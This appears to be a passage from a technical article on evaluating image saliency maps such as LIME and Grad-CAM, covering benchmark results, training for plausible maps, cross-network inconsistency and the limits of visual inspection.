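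The default fill can hide evidence in a different way. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold. If a patch contains part of the shape and its mean colour is brighter than the threshold, filling the patch with that colour keeps those pixels above the threshold. The detector still outputs 1, so LIME gives the patch a weight of about zero.

LIME also does not identify missing evidence. If one necessary pixel is too dark, the detector outputs 0 for the original image. Under the conditions of Garreau and Mardaoui's proof, it also outputs 0 for every altered copy, so all the weights are zero. The weights therefore do not show the user which pixel kept the detector from finding the shape.

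LIME can also make the opposite error and highlight too much of the image. When patches share a shape, LIME splits the weight equally between them, even if one contains only a tiny part of the shape. The display then highlights that whole patch, though most of it has no effect on the detector.

### The pointing game and pixel flipping

*Playing the Network Backward* reports that on ResNet-50, LIME hit the object in 92.6% of images in the pointing game but did no better than a plain gradient map in a removal test. The researchers used 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects and repeated the tests on VGG-16 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They ran LIME with 80 SLIC superpixels and 1,000 altered copies of each image, filling the hidden superpixels with a mean colour.

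The removal test, called pixel flipping, resembles deletion, but the version in the table stops after about a fifth of the pixels. A program removes the highest-ranked pixels in small steps, plots the class score before softmax, and measures the area under the curve. For the last column, the program instead adds up each map's values within squares of 39 by 39 pixels and removes whole squares. Higher scores are better in the pointing game, and lower scores are better in both removal tests.

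| Classifier | Method | Pointing game | Pointing game, one random top pixel | Pixel flipping | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.926 | 0.729 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.556 | 0.556 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.862 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.972 | 0.826 | 12.62 | 5.79 |
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 0.738 | 0.738 | 10.96 | 6.47 |
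| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.823 | 12.47 | 5.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 7.68 | 5.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain gradient | 0.361 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 6.03 |

In pixel flipping, where the program removes pixels, LIME was clearly worse than the gradient on VGG-16, clearly better on ViT-B/16, and not meaningfully different on ResNet-50. LIME's large lead in the pointing game therefore did not predict its pixel-flipping results.

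The scoring rule inflated LIME's result in the pointing game. All pixels in LIME's top superpixel share the highest value, and the program counted a hit if any of them lay on the object. On ResNet-50, LIME typically had 1,058 such pixels per image, whereas Grad-CAM and gradient maps typically had one. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random, LIME's score fell from 0.926 to 0.729, below Grad-CAM's 0.862.

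Pixel flipping has its own biases against LIME. The program ranked pixels by absolute value, so it treated a patch with a large negative weight as important evidence for the class. Removing such a patch should raise the score, which makes LIME look worse. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it sets negative values to zero. Gradient maps may also benefit because their top pixels are scattered. Removing them leaves a speckled picture, which could lower the score even if the individual pixels mattered little.

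The patch-removal results support this explanation. When the program removed whole squares, LIME beat the gradient on all three classifiers. Grad-CAM, which the researchers did not run on ViT-B/16, beat LIME on the other two. The benchmark therefore does not show that LIME is generally as unfaithful as a plain gradient map.

### Training networks to have plausible maps

If a plausible map showed that a network used the right evidence, training a network to produce plausible maps should improve its behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10 and added a shortcut that helped to predict the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the clothing in 95%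 of the training images.

They compared ordinary training with four extra training goals. One penalised gradient values outside the clothing, and another rewarded a match between the network's gradient map and the clothing's outline. The other two changed the training images. One added copies showing only the clothing, and the other hid the clothing and discouraged confident answers.

Dembinsky and colleagues then measured four things separately:

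- Robustness: accuracy on new images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the clothing.
- Reliance: accuracy on images showing only the clothing, minus accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.
- Plausibility: the share of the map's total value that fell on the clothing, for six explanation methods including LIME.
- Faithfulness, which they call fidelity: how well the map's ranking of pixels or superpixels predicted the effect of removing them.

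The two goals that acted on the maps increased plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Training on the clothing alone was the most effective goal, although it increased plausibility only modestly. It worked best with the coloured square and the strongest background shortcut, because removing everything except the clothing also removed the shortcut. It worked less well with the tint, which also covered the clothing.

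The gains in plausibility were also clearest in gradient-based maps, which the training had targeted, and weaker in maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion. Someone who looked only at gradient maps could easily have overestimated how much the network had changed.

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed parts of the image in n steps, once from the most to the least important and once in the reverse order. The score is

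DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where Mᵢ is 1 if the label is unchanged after i steps of removing the most important parts first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for removing the least important parts first. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the label changes at the first step in one order but survives two steps in the other, the score is 1 + 0.42 = 1.42. A map with the opposite ranking would score −1.42.

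When the background shortcut was strongest, extra training on the clothing alone made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. Before that training, maps could score well by marking the shortcut, because the network used it. A map that is brightest on a coloured square in the corner is correct for a network that relies on the square, even though it looks wrong.

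These images were artificial, and the faithfulness score has the usual problem that removing parts of an image creates unnatural pictures. The experiment still shows that researchers can make maps look much better without a similar improvement in the network's behaviour.

Developers can also mislead users on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned networks to make saliency maps, including Grad-CAM's, unreliable (*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, 2019). Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the difference between LIME's altered copies and real data (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2020). Their classifiers for tables of personal data made biased decisions about real people but gave harmless answers whenever an input looked like one of LIME's copies, so LIME's explanations showed the harmless behaviour.

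### Consistent maps of networks that predict human ratings

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* examined whether saliency maps can show what people notice in a picture. Its networks performed regression rather than classification, predicting the average rating that 25 people had given an AI-generated image for how authentic it looked. The researchers left six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small add-on for each to turn its features into a rating. They trained ten versions of each add-on, varying the random starting weights and the division of the 1,367 images.

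They explained the predictions with three methods. Grad-CAM used the predicted rating instead of a class score. LIME ran as usual, with up to 150 SLIC superpixels. The third method blanked out squares of three sizes around each pixel and recorded how much the rating fell.

Versions of the same network had similar maps, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and from 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Some similarity is expected, because all ten versions used the same unchanged pretrained network.

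Different networks generally produced different maps. Correlations between their maps were moderate at best for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and close to zero for masking, apart from 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. Poor prediction by some networks does not fully explain the differences, since the networks Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the human ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63.

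Because the maps disagree, a map from one successful network is weak evidence about what people looked at. A psychologist who studied only Barlow Twins might draw different conclusions from one who studied only DenseNet161. The maps could still all be faithful, since different networks may use different evidence.

The two VGG networks show particularly clearly how consistent explanations can mislead. Their Grad-CAM maps were among the most consistent, with correlations of 0.99 between versions. LIME's surrogate also fitted them better than it fitted the other networks, with an average R² of 0.56 for one and 0.60 for the other. However, the two networks' predictions matched people's ratings of image quality better than the ratings of authenticity they had been trained to predict. After the researchers accounted for quality, the correlation with authenticity was only 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03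 for VGG19. A viewer who saw the same region marked every time might conclude that it made the image look authentic, when the network had mainly learned to recognise quality.

Combining the networks improved the predictions but did not show which explanation was right. The average prediction of all 60 versions correlated with the human ratings at 0.73. LIME's surrogate approximated this combined model fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but LIME's maps correlated with those from masking at only about 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers concluded that LIME could not replace the much slower masking method.

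### What visual inspection is good for

Saliency maps are useful for finding possible flaws to test. If a map highlights the sky beside a parachutist, or an identification code in the corner of a scanned page, the classifier may be using a shortcut. Researchers can test this by changing the suspected evidence and seeing how the classifier responds. For a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies, they could replace the snow behind the wolves with grass and put snow behind the huskies. If the predicted labels change with the background, the classifier is relying on it, regardless of how the original maps looked.

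Such an experiment needs a control, because almost any alteration can lower a classifier's score. The researcher can make equally large changes elsewhere in the picture and compare the effects. The shape of the altered area also matters. When Dembinsky and colleagues hid the clothing during training, they covered it with a circle, because a shirt-shaped hole would have revealed the answer. The researcher should also repeat the test on randomly chosen images, since the picture that prompted the suspicion may be unusual.

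A reassuring map is much weaker evidence that a classifier has no flaw. The patches may be too coarse to reveal the flaw, as with the identification codes on scanned pages, or the flaw may involve a property of the whole image, such as a tint.

Visual inspection also reveals faults in the explanation procedure. A viewer can quickly notice a heat map that is misaligned with the photograph, a method that gives the same map for every image, or a LIME explanation that treats an entire digit as one superpixel. A poor deletion score might indicate a problem in these cases, but it would not identify the cause.
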